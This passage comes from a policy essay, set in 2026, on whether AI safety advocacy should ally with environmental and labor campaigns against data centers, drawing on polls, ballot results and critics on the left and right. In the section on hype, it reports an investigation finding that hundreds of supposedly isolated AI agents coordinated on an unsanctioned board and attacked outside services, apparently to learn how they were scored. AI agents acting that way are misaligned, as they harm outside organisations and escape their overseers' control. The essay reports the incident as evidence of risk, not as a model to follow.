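They also disagreed about the bill's export controls, which would restrict sales of computing hardware to countries that lack laws protecting people from AI's dangers, workers from its effects, and the environment. The reader saw these controls as the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was proposing, and thought Sanders cared more about the AI safety conditions than the others. Purser did not see why the United States should use its shrinking lead in chips to press American labor and environmental priorities on other countries. Purser's argument is stronger. A government might be willing to test frontier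 models but not to adopt the labor and environmental rules, and the bill would still restrict its access to chips.

Another reader defended coalition building by citing the YIMBY movement, whose supporters want cities to allow more housing. The example supports keeping AI safety separate at least as well. The movement includes property developers, libertarians, young renters and socialists, some of whom detest each other, but they agree on building more homes and leave their other demands to other organizations.

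The evidence since March 2026 is mixed. Republican nominees in Michigan and Pennsylvania supported pauses on data centers, so support for that policy has not been confined to the left. Dan Bonello, who organized against the Howell project, described a crowd that ranged from goths to grandmothers with walkers and said, "It's not political." Heninger's history suggests this is because national parties send voters fewer signals about local disputes. American environmentalism became easier to identify with one party after it turned from local pollution to the global climate. AI safety advocates might therefore risk less by working with the neighbors of a proposed site than with national climate organizations. But this evidence does not show that Republicans who want to stop a nearby data center would stay in a campaign that also demanded emission limits.

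### Republicans who worry about AI

Advocates of keeping AI safety a separate cause are afraid of losing politicians like Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described him as betting that children's safety, fears about jobs and rising costs could turn his party against the big technology companies. In February 2026 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GRID Act. Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026) that the bill would require data centers to have their own power sources so that consumers would not bear the cost. In Missourinet's *Missouri's Josh Hawley says major tech companies should pay for energy* (2026), Hawley said he also wants a law requiring data centers to pay for their own water.

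Senator Hawley and environmental groups both object to how much electricity and water data centers use, but Hawley's concern is household bills. A company could satisfy him by burning gas for power on site, which would protect other customers but raise emissions. In May, according to his office, he introduced a bill to suspend the federal gas tax, a step that works against climate policy by making fuel cheaper. When a reporter asked him in March about a data center moratorium, he replied that without guarantees on electricity and water, residents would "start saying no to all of these data centers" (St. Joseph Post's *Missouri U.S. Senator on data center moratorium* (2026)). He seemed to be warning the industry more than endorsing a halt.

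Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, is another potential ally against the AI industry, according to Understanding AI. He has committed billions of dollars to restoring wetlands and protecting the state from floods, but he has blocked state and local efforts to cut emissions and carefully avoided mentioning climate change. So he will fund protection against some effects of warming as long as it isn't called climate policy. If a bill combined AI licensing with emission limits, he and Hawley would have to accept limits that neither has shown any interest in, whereas a separate AI bill would not require this.

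Republican votes still matter after the 2026 midterms, because President Trump can veto what a Democratic Congress passes. But it is unclear how many of those votes an environmental provision would lose. Hawley and DeSantis may have other reasons to reject strict AI rules, and neither is known to have opposed an AI bill because of a climate clause.

Working with them also brings in other causes. When asked about the risks of AI in February, Hawley put the loss of paying jobs "at the top of the list", and in March he named child safety as the most immediate priority. An AI safety group that wants his help will have to talk about work and children, much as a group that wants Food & Water Watch's help will have to talk about power plants. The second-cause essay partly accepts this, because it calls for each political side to have its own reason to care. In practice, separatists must therefore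 decide which second causes are worth their drawbacks.

### What the left's defenders answer

Several readers of the second-cause essay thought it sought support from the wrong political side. One wrote that the left had long opposed using AI, helping to build it or leaving it unregulated, whereas the right's best-known slogan, "beat China", mostly encourages an arms race. The essayist replied that much of the left considers AI a scam, and so disagrees with AI safety advocates about whether it will transform the world. The reader cited two left-wing writers who had warned that AI might destroy humanity, but another participant thought both were really complaining about cultural decline.

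This disagreement matters more for a joint bill than for a protest. Someone who thinks AI is a scam can vote to stop a data center but has little reason to support an office that licenses frontier models, because the office is worth funding only if the models could become dangerous.

The same reader made a more uncomfortable charge, that AI safety advocates had been "allergic to the left" and had suffered for it. In the reader's view, many of them lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives, so they joined AI companies to make the technology safer and ended up helping the companies race. The essayist answered that most employees of these companies were simply apolitical technologists, but the charge was about the minority of employees who joined out of concern for safety. It has some historical support, since according to Transformer, the same warnings about AI that now alarm activists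 inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. But an alliance with labor or environmental groups might not have kept such people out of the industry.

The reader also thought that the most likely way for AI to kill everyone is by first giving a few people dictatorial power. On that view, rules that reserve advanced AI for governments and a few approved companies could increase the danger, and opposing concentrated power would then be load-bearing politics by the essay's definition. This is a good argument for joining campaigns on democratic control of AI, but it doesn't support putting emission limits in the same law.

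Transformer objects that a movement focused on superintelligence will stay small. It discussed a violent attack that AI safety groups condemned but some other opponents of AI celebrated. It suggested that advocates had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition through which frightened people could act politically. People who want to keep AI safety separate can cite Heninger's point that a single issue has more potential supporters than a long list, though those potential supporters may not take part.

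Climate campaigners disagree about neutrality as well. According to an article in the Green European Journal, leaving out divisive subjects such as Palestine might protect broad support for climate policy, but some believe a neutral message could backfire. Some campaigners expect to win more people by linking climate policy to help for workers whose jobs it threatens. That help would compensate people who lose from climate policy, whereas cleaner data centers would not compensate people who lose from strict rules on AI models.

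Some commentators think the parties will divide over AI as soon as enough voters care about it, whatever advocates say about other subjects. They recommend passing safety bills quietly while the issue is still obscure. It is probably too late for that, now that a senator has declared AI a national emergency. Another suggestion is that conservative and progressive groups make their own cases honestly and support each other without a common platform. Both could oppose the same data center, one over its emissions and the other over its models, without having to defend each other's claims. But they would give up the bargaining power of a joint moratorium, because either group could accept a deal that left the other with nothing.

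## Critics who accept only one of the two dangers, or neither

Most people who want to keep AI safety separate from environmental causes accept that both dangers are real, but other critics of a joint agenda accept only one, or neither. Some environmentalists, labor writers and left-wing journalists take pollution and layoffs seriously but think talk of AI catastrophe mainly serves the AI companies. Some people who worry about climate change want more AI because they expect it to help cut emissions. Several prominent investors and Republicans, including President Trump, oppose both agendas and treat them as a single movement.

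### Who gains from the warnings

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, supported the warning and put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent. Soon afterward Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), an article in the left-leaning American Prospect, called the result "mass panic" and the worst possible setting for making policy.

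Amodei suggested letting the biggest AI firms coordinate their pace. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, because cartels raise prices that way. Wimbish and Dayen thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already forming something like a cartel by setting up a standards body to police themselves. They also suspected a financial motive, since the companies were spending investors' money so fast that a slowdown might be a relief.

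Other writers on the left made narrower complaints. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the proposed antitrust exemption "a ruse" but also suggested how to structure AI safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, considered Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, and wanted someone other than Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. These writers disagree with AI safety advocates more about who should control the response than about whether to have one.

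Brian Merchant, who called Sanders's remarks on existential risk "alienating" to some on the labor left, told Understanding AI that many people in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance. Employers already use it to replace tasks, worsen working conditions and watch their staff. Someone who sees AI this way may hear a warning about superintelligence as praise for a product managers use against workers. Merchant conceded that labor has no single demand to offer instead of a pause, and doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, could name one.

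Some climate activists think AI has no value that could justify its emissions. Sage Lenier, who founded a climate education nonprofit, called it "a waste of emissions" and terrible for every community with a data center (Boyle, 2024, *This climate activist says AI is 'useless, unsustainable'*). She expects climate change to cause mass malnourishment, if not starvation, within a generation, so in her view the AI industry is making a real disaster worse and producing nothing useful in return.

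### Hype, distraction and capture

The blogger Scott Alexander divides the case against AI companies into three charges. One is that they exaggerate the danger to advertise their product, since a system capable of killing everyone would surely also be capable of office work. Another is that stories about extinction distract from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third, which Alexander considers the most popular, is regulatory capture, in which companies help write rules that only they can satisfy and so keep smaller competitors out.

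Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that independent experts are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented at major conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Alexander added that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

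This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are correct, because AI researchers have no record of predicting extinctions. Sincere people can also ask for rules that suit them. Hanley and Rao could therefore be wrong about Amodei's motives and still right to oppose an antitrust exemption, since competitors allowed to discuss safety in private could also discuss prices.

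The left also has reason to be suspicious because AI safety researchers are close to the AI industry. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* compares them to environmentalists who accept that the world will keep using fossil fuels and work on cleaner coal or safer pipelines. Someone with that outlook might be fairly comfortable moving from pipeline safety to a fracking company. Most environmentalists want to replace fossil fuels altogether. Many AI safety researchers, by contrast, agree with AI developers that very capable AI is the best route to a wonderful future, and disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make it safe. An environmental group may therefore wonder whether its new partners want to stop the industry or improve it.

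The charge that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms is plausible for legislatures, which have limited time. But in survey experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about AI catastrophe did not reduce people's concern about present harms.

Events have weakened the charge of hype more than the critics' other arguments. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems and, two months later, broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the second attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored their test. Both targets were outside organizations, and an outside evaluator examined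 the evidence, so this was not just a company boasting about its product.

Wimbish and Dayen don't dispute the attacks, which they mention as events that deepened the frenzy. They could reasonably say that careless engineers caused the attacks and that neither came close to killing anyone. But hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered, which is hard to reconcile with Merchant's picture of AI as ordinary automation. Such systems are also hard to call "useless", as Lenier did in 2024, although her complaint about emissions doesn't depend on that claim.

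### Is existing law enough?

Wimbish and Dayen ask, under their headline, why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws". The argument appeals to people who otherwise agree on little. NetChoice (2023), a trade association for technology companies, used it to oppose bigger government. It listed common worries about AI alongside the laws and agencies that could already address them: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for biased hiring, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for deceptive marketing, copyright law for stolen work, and civil suits for defamation and deepfakes. Critics on the left presumably want agencies to use these powers much more aggressively than NetChoice's members do.

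The argument for enforcing existing laws before asking for new ones is strongest for present harms. If an employer uses a biased hiring system, an agency can investigate and the applicants can sue. Under environmental law, an official can even refuse a permit for gas turbines before they emit anything. Someone whose main concern is a data center's pollution can therefore sensibly ask for better enforcement first.

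It works less well for catastrophic AI risk, because all the powers on NetChoice's list mainly punish harm after it has happened. The prospect of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful, but a developer can't compensate for a disaster that costs far more than the company is worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction. American computer crime law also mostly targets people who break into systems intentionally, so it fits poorly with an attack that AI agents began on their own.

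The federal government did find one existing power that could stop a model in advance. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, argued that the episode showed the need for a transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate federal framework for such risks. It wanted Congress to narrow the leading proposal's limits on state laws and somewhat strengthen its federal powers before passing it. So Wimbish and Dayen are right that existing law can be applied even to a frontier model. But officials had to use a power that Congress designed for controlling exports, and a developer could not know in advance what would satisfy them.

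Agencies also need the means to enforce existing laws. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former FTC adviser on AI, warned that many agencies lack the money for the extra work and that court challenges could limit their authority. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, found wide agreement that the government should apply existing laws to AI where it can, but said it was "murky" what this means in practice.

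In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, published in The American Prospect three days after Wimbish and Dayen's article, Moran (2026) recommended rebuilding the technical staff that Congress lost in 1995 under Newt Gingrich. This would suit both sides, because lawmakers with their own experts would depend less on Amodei's account of the danger, and those experts could tell them if the danger is real.

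### AI as a tool against climate change

Some people who want to limit global warming oppose restrictions on AI because they expect it to save more energy than it uses. The best-known are from the technology industry. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold it back. Bill Gates, who invests heavily in clean energy, said in June 2024 that people should not worry too much about the electricity data centers use, because AI would help to save more. Both men have large interests in technology companies, as does almost everyone who knows the industry well.

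Most of the uses they have in mind are real. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), by David Rolnick and colleagues, describes dozens, including forecasting wind and solar output so that grid operators need less backup power, searching for better battery materials, reducing energy use in buildings and detecting deforestation from satellite images. Google DeepMind has used AI to reduce the energy needed to cool the company's data centers, and later to control the superheated gas in an experimental fusion reactor. Rolnick and colleagues took no position on a data center moratorium, which nobody was proposing at the time.

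Most of these examples don't require the largest models. A program that predicts tomorrow's wind needs far less computing power than a frontier model, and a ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop it. It could also keep running during a halt to new data centers, because existing ones would stay open, though a long halt might make computing time scarcer and more expensive. Rolnick and colleagues' list is therefore a good reason to exempt climate research from restrictions on computing power, but not a strong reason to keep building at the present speed.

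Schmidt's bet also assumes that much more capable AI will produce breakthroughs, such as cheap fusion power, that specialized systems would not. A system that good at science might also be good at designing pathogens and harder to control. People who accept catastrophic AI risk therefore have to weigh a larger climate benefit against a larger danger from the same progress. The bet is an easy choice only for someone who already considers that danger small.

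Supporters of the bet also have to explain why new inventions would reach power grids quickly. Solar panels are already cheap, but developers still wait for grid connections and permits, which AI can't grant. Still, cheap solar panels have succeeded, so it is wrong to dismiss technology as an excuse for delay. Estimates of AI's net effect on emissions vary widely.

### Opponents of both agendas

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen grouped the two causes together two years before American campaigners started to join them. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) alleges a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and lists its names, starting with "existential risk" and "sustainability" and going on to others such as the precautionary principle and degrowth.

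Andreessen considers growth the source of everything good. He argues that only technology can sustain it, because natural resources are limited and populations are shrinking in rich countries. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says governments can't direct this process because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. In his view, regulators who try will cause stagnation, and people will then fight over what is left. He calls preventing AI that would have saved lives "a form of murder".

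Andreessen accepts that pollution does harm, but he thinks inventive societies clean it up while stagnant ones fail to. His example is the Aral Sea, a vast lake that nearly dried up after Soviet planners diverted its rivers. He wants far more nuclear power. In an essay for his firm, a16z, he included "ways to solve climate change" among the things AI could help produce, much as Schmidt does. But one of his main statistics is misleading. He notes that American carbon emissions per person are lower than a century ago, but the population has roughly tripled since then, and warming depends on total emissions.

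Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, links climate activism and warnings about AI in religious terms. In private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, quoted by Reason (2025), he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science." He said its "legionnaires" include the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for over two decades that AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said the Antichrist is "someone like Greta".

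Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains Thiel's theory that Thunberg and Yudkowsky mean no harm but promote treaties, uniform regulations and AI moratoriums that a future tyrant could take over. Thiel doesn't deny the dangers. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, an essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe in First Things, refers to "the existential dangers of climate change, artificial intelligence, demographic collapse, and nuclear weapons". But he is more afraid of the government that people might accept to be safe from them.

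David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who concentrates on AI and data centers, told CBS News in September 2026 that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). A year earlier, Sacks had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism (Fortune, 2025). His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is weak evidence of the effect of one foundation's grants. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also wants AI's benefits.

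### Fear as a route to control

All three men believe that fear of catastrophe leads people to accept stagnation, central control or both. Nuclear power gives them at least one good example. Fear of accidents helped stop utilities from building many plants, and they burned more coal and gas instead, so precaution against one danger made another worse. A pause in AI could do similar harm if it delayed a useful discovery about batteries.

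Governments have restricted dangerous technologies, including the chemicals covered by the ozone treaty, without ending growth or creating a world state. Andreessen could fairly object that AI matters far more to the economy than those chemicals did. That is a reason to write narrow rules, such as requiring tests only for frontier models, and to check what the rules cost.

Thiel's argument is itself precautionary. He wants people to be wary of treaties that could prevent disasters, because a tyrant might one day misuse those treaties and the harm would perhaps be irreversible. To decide between the fear of disaster and the fear of tyranny, people would have to compare how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's language prevents this comparison, because nobody can discuss a carbon price on its merits with someone who associates it with the Antichrist.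 Lichtenberg also observes that the theory condemns everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments. This is a reason for suspicion but, like the left's suspicion of Amodei, it can't show that the argument is wrong.

The best answer is that governments can take control of AI without any safety law. Trump has rejected calls for guardrails, but his Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its models. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Trump has also hinted that he favors public stakes in AI companies, an idea Sacks opposed when Sanders proposed it. Trump considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). A licensing law with published standards and a right of appeal would limit officials more than one president's judgment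 does. If an AI system caused a major disaster, a frightened public would probably accept much harsher controls than anyone is proposing now.

### When opponents join the causes themselves

On September 14, 2026, Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He also alleged a single "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. Conservative writers have developed the comparison. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* describes warnings about AI as "the climate template" and cites failed predictions for specific dates, such as an ice-free Arctic. Such failures are a weakness of some climate campaigning, and Coxon's remark about the end of the decade could also prove wrong. But failed predictions have no bearing on whether OpenAI's agents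 broke into Hugging Face.

Joint campaigning can't have caused this hostility. Andreessen published his list in 2023, and Thiel gave his lectures before Food & Water Watch called for a halt to data centers or any member of Congress supported one. Yudkowsky had kept to AI for most of his career, much as separatists recommend, but Thiel still grouped him with Thunberg.

Some critics treat opponents of data centers the same way. An August 2026 episode of the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, covered new limits on data center construction in Texas and Pennsylvania. According to Shortform's summary (2026), two of the hosts blamed "doomerism" about AI for the public opposition behind those limits. Yet many local opponents worry mainly about water, so people who have never thought about superintelligence may be described as opposing it.

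Keeping the causes apart therefore won't stop opponents from linking them, but it can leave opponents with less evidence. Dossier cites Bill McKibben's signature on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk as proof that the same people are behind both movements. That statement concerned AI and did not mention climate change. The Center would have had to turn away a famous supporter to deny its critics this example, which seems a large sacrifice. A joint bill would give critics much more evidence, because they could quote its climate provisions.

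The difference matters most for undecided politicians. A Republican senator who supports licensing frontier models can answer Trump's comparison by showing that the bill doesn't regulate emissions. Climate campaigners have less to lose from the comparison because the parties divided over climate change long before Trump compared it to AI.

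## What joining the causes does to public and partisan support

Supporters of a joint agenda expect it to attract more people than it drives away, and those who want to keep the causes separate expect the opposite. Polls and local votes from 2026 show fairly well what Americans think about data centers and about AI. There is less evidence on how people react to combining the two causes, and most of it comes from climate policy.

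### Who opposes data centers, and why

In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans for the first time about building AI data centers where they live. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans opposed the data centers and 48 percent of Americans strongly opposed them. By comparison, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed the data centers.

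The level of opposition to local data centers depends on the question. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) describes a mid-August poll for Heatmap Pro in which 75 percent of 2,045 registered voters opposed a facility near their community. After the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition lower. Politico's figures are lower still, probably because many of its respondents choose a neutral answer. In January, 28 percent opposed a data center within three miles of their home, 37 percent supported one, and 36 percent did neither. By October, opposition had reached 50 percent, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026).

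In April, Gallup asked data center opponents to explain their opposition in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy, and 16 percent mentioned pollution. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other costs. Most of the few remaining answers were worries about AI itself. An AI safety group that joins these opponents is therefore joining people who mostly object for other reasons.

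Environmental concern increases opposition to data centers but is not necessary for it. Gallup found that 78 percent of people who worry about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, as did 52 percent of those who don't. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a June survey of more than 3,200 adults, asked a similar open question and found that "water" and "power" were the most common words among opponents in both parties, but that Democrats used "environment" far more often than Republicans did. In January, the Pew Research Center (2026) likewise found that Democrats were 19 points more likely than Republicans to call data centers mostly bad for the environment, but only 11 points more likely to call them mostly bad for home energy costs. A campaign that wants Republican support would do better to talk about energy bills and well water than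 about the environment, and better still not to mention the climate.

Payments might also persuade many opponents to drop their objections, and the coalition would lose each neighbor who accepted. The University of Virginia team asked people who did not already support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, although 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. People may answer differently when a real developer makes an offer, but President Trump was already urging developers in October to pay communities a "dividend".

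### The parties are moving apart

In January, Politico found no real difference between the parties in views of a nearby data center. By July, 53 percent of 2024 Kamala Harris voters opposed one within three miles, compared with 33 percent of Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) described attitudes as more negative and more polarized than six months earlier. Republicans still disliked data centers. In the August poll for Heatmap Pro, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans and 75 points among Democrats.

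Trump's support for data centers probably explains some of this. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports a January Politico poll of 2,093 adults that asked about national construction in two ways. Among Harris voters, 49 percent supported a plan to build more data centers, but only 28 percent supported a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers. Among voters undecided about the midterms, the figures were 36 and 15 percent. The second question added both Trump and AI, so their effects can't be separated. But a president can evidently make a building project partisan even without a coalition of climate and AI safety groups.

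Fear of AI catastrophe is widespread. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI threatening human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) put the share who saw at least a moderate risk at about two-thirds. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

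Liberals and conservatives used to be about equally likely to worry about AI ending humanity. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about it, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the liberal figure had risen to 61 percent, while the conservative figure had barely changed. A second poll, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found a similar division over whether AI's risks are very serious.

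| Poll, 2026 | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, January | Data centers are mostly bad for the environment | 50% | | 31% |
| Pew Research Center, January | Data centers are mostly bad for home energy costs | 44% | | 33% |
| Gallup, March | Strongly oppose a local AI data center | 56% | 48% | 39% |
| Politico, July | Oppose a data center within three miles | 53% (Harris voters) | | 33% (Trump voters) |
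| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% (liberals) | | 44% (conservatives) |

The questions differ too much for exact comparisons, but the parties are roughly as far apart on the danger of AI as on the environmental harm from data centers. This slightly weakens the case for keeping the causes separate, because AI safety is no longer politically neutral. It doesn't show that an alliance is harmless, since the joint campaigns began in late 2025 and may have contributed to the gap, along with Trump's attacks on AI safety and other AI developments in those years. More than two in five conservatives still worry about extinction, and a joint bill could lose their support.

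A CNBC poll from October is the best evidence on whether conservative opposition to data centers extends to AI. As quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), it found that 40 percent of people who identify with Trump's MAGA movement would oppose a data center within 10 miles of home, and 29 percent would support one. But about 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and only 27 percent favored a pause. Many of these voters could therefore join a campaign against a local data center, but most would not support a campaign to freeze AI.

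### Forty-seven local votes

The side that wanted limits on data centers won nearly all of the local votes that Sanders cited in the Senate. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local contests on November 3, and that side won 40 of them. It had also won all six contests earlier in the year, for a total of 46 out of 47.

On November 3 voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The 27 included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine. Some measures had no legal force, and seven of the 13 defeated measures only asked voters to express support. There were therefore fewer new restrictions than the 46 that news reports have sometimes claimed. Data center opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where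 voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

The measures dealt with land, construction and money. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, a development now needs residents' approval if it would take up more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need more than half a million gallons of water a day.

The arguments over the data center measures were about the same issues as the measures themselves. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction as the main concerns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise, and pressure on local grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes anger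 over utility costs and pollution, and connects the results to years of work by Black environmental organizers. Of these concerns, the speed of AI construction is the closest to an AI safety argument, but people can object to it without having thought about loss of control.

Republican areas seem to have voted the same way. Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests, and the towns that approved bans included Defiance, Urbana, Piqua and Upper Sandusky, all in counties that Trump carried easily in 2024. Adams County, also heavily Republican, adopted zoning rules for data centers. Trapnell also cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University that found 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. Bonatesta's count isn't broken down by party, and people who vote on a local measure may differ from their county as a whole. Still, the bans could hardly have passed in these towns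 without many Republican votes.

The 47 contests are not a random sample of the country, because a data center usually gets on the ballot when a developer has proposed one nearby or residents were angry enough to collect signatures. The results are strong evidence that a local campaign against data centers can win in a Republican town, but not that a national moratorium with wider conditions could win.

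### Does one worry crowd out another?

A joint campaign could also fail if, as people become more anxious about one danger, such as a recession, they become less anxious about others. Psychologists who study climate opinion call this idea the finite pool of worry. If it is right, environmentalists might hesitate to mention extinction, for fear that it would make smog seem trivial.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related claim by critics, that warnings about AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harm or a benefit, and then reported how worried they were. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*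 (2026), a review that covers the experiments, describes them as evidence against distraction in individuals, but adds that stories about catastrophe could still affect what governments regulate and what funders pay for. Participants also read the headlines only once and answered immediately, whereas a political campaign lasts for months.

The pandemic, recession and social unrest of 2020 provided a natural test of the finite pool of worry in American climate opinion. Resources for the Future's *Climate Insights 2020* (2020) compared a survey from that year with earlier ones and found that the crises had not made people less willing to support government action on climate change. But support for a policy doesn't measure worry, since a person can keep favoring efficiency standards while hardly thinking about the climate.

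Neither piece of evidence compares AI catastrophe with climate change directly. The present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's study all came from AI, so a reader could connect them with AI catastrophe, and the crises of 2020 did not involve AI. An experiment could settle the matter fairly cheaply by showing some participants a warning about superintelligence and then asking all participants about global warming.

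Polls from 2026 fit the view that worry about AI and worry about the environment can grow together. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), which draws on a Pew survey of 10,548 adults, reports that the share of Americans who considered data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 percent in January to 54 percent in August. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also reports growing concern about AI's environmental impact over the year. Fear of AI itself was rising in the same months. But these people were worried about the environmental effects of AI, and may have worried less about forests or flooding.

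Money and staff time are more clearly limited than people's capacity to worry. The Climate Emergency Fund moved grants to data center campaigns, and it can't also spend that money on fighting pipelines. Environmental groups therefore have more reason to fear that a partnership will divert their budgets than that it will make their members stop caring about the environment.

### Climate packages in experiments

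The most encouraging research on bundling is a 2020 study in which Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes tested whether other policies could make climate policy more popular. They used conjoint experiments, in which people evaluate hypothetical packages whose contents vary randomly and independently, so researchers can estimate how much support each item adds or removes. The two experiments tested 40 climate, social and economic policies with 2,476 Americans, according to Auburn University's announcement of a talk by Bergquist. Including affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee made packages more popular, particularly among people of color.

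Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* reports that public support was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for climate packages that included a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionized clean energy jobs than for packages with no economic policy.

Accounts differ on how Republicans reacted. Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) wrote that combining climate reforms with economic and social policy expanded support "even among Republicans". According to UC Santa Barbara's summary of later research, support in the 2020 study rose among Democrats and stayed the same among Republicans. If the summary is right, the packages increased total support without reducing it among Republicans, which would please campaigners seeking more supporters, but they also widened the gap between the parties, which would worry those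 concerned about polarization.

The later research, by Renae Marshall and colleagues, asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies, alone or paired with one other measure. Adding infrastructure spending or economic redistribution made no significant difference to support. Adding a social justice policy, such as race and gender quotas for infrastructure contracts, reduced support among conservatives and moderates and did not raise it among liberals. Conservative measures did not help either. Adding a pause on new environmental regulations reduced support among liberals and moderates and did not raise it among conservatives. The team attributes these results to people opposing policies they dislike more strongly than they support policies they like.

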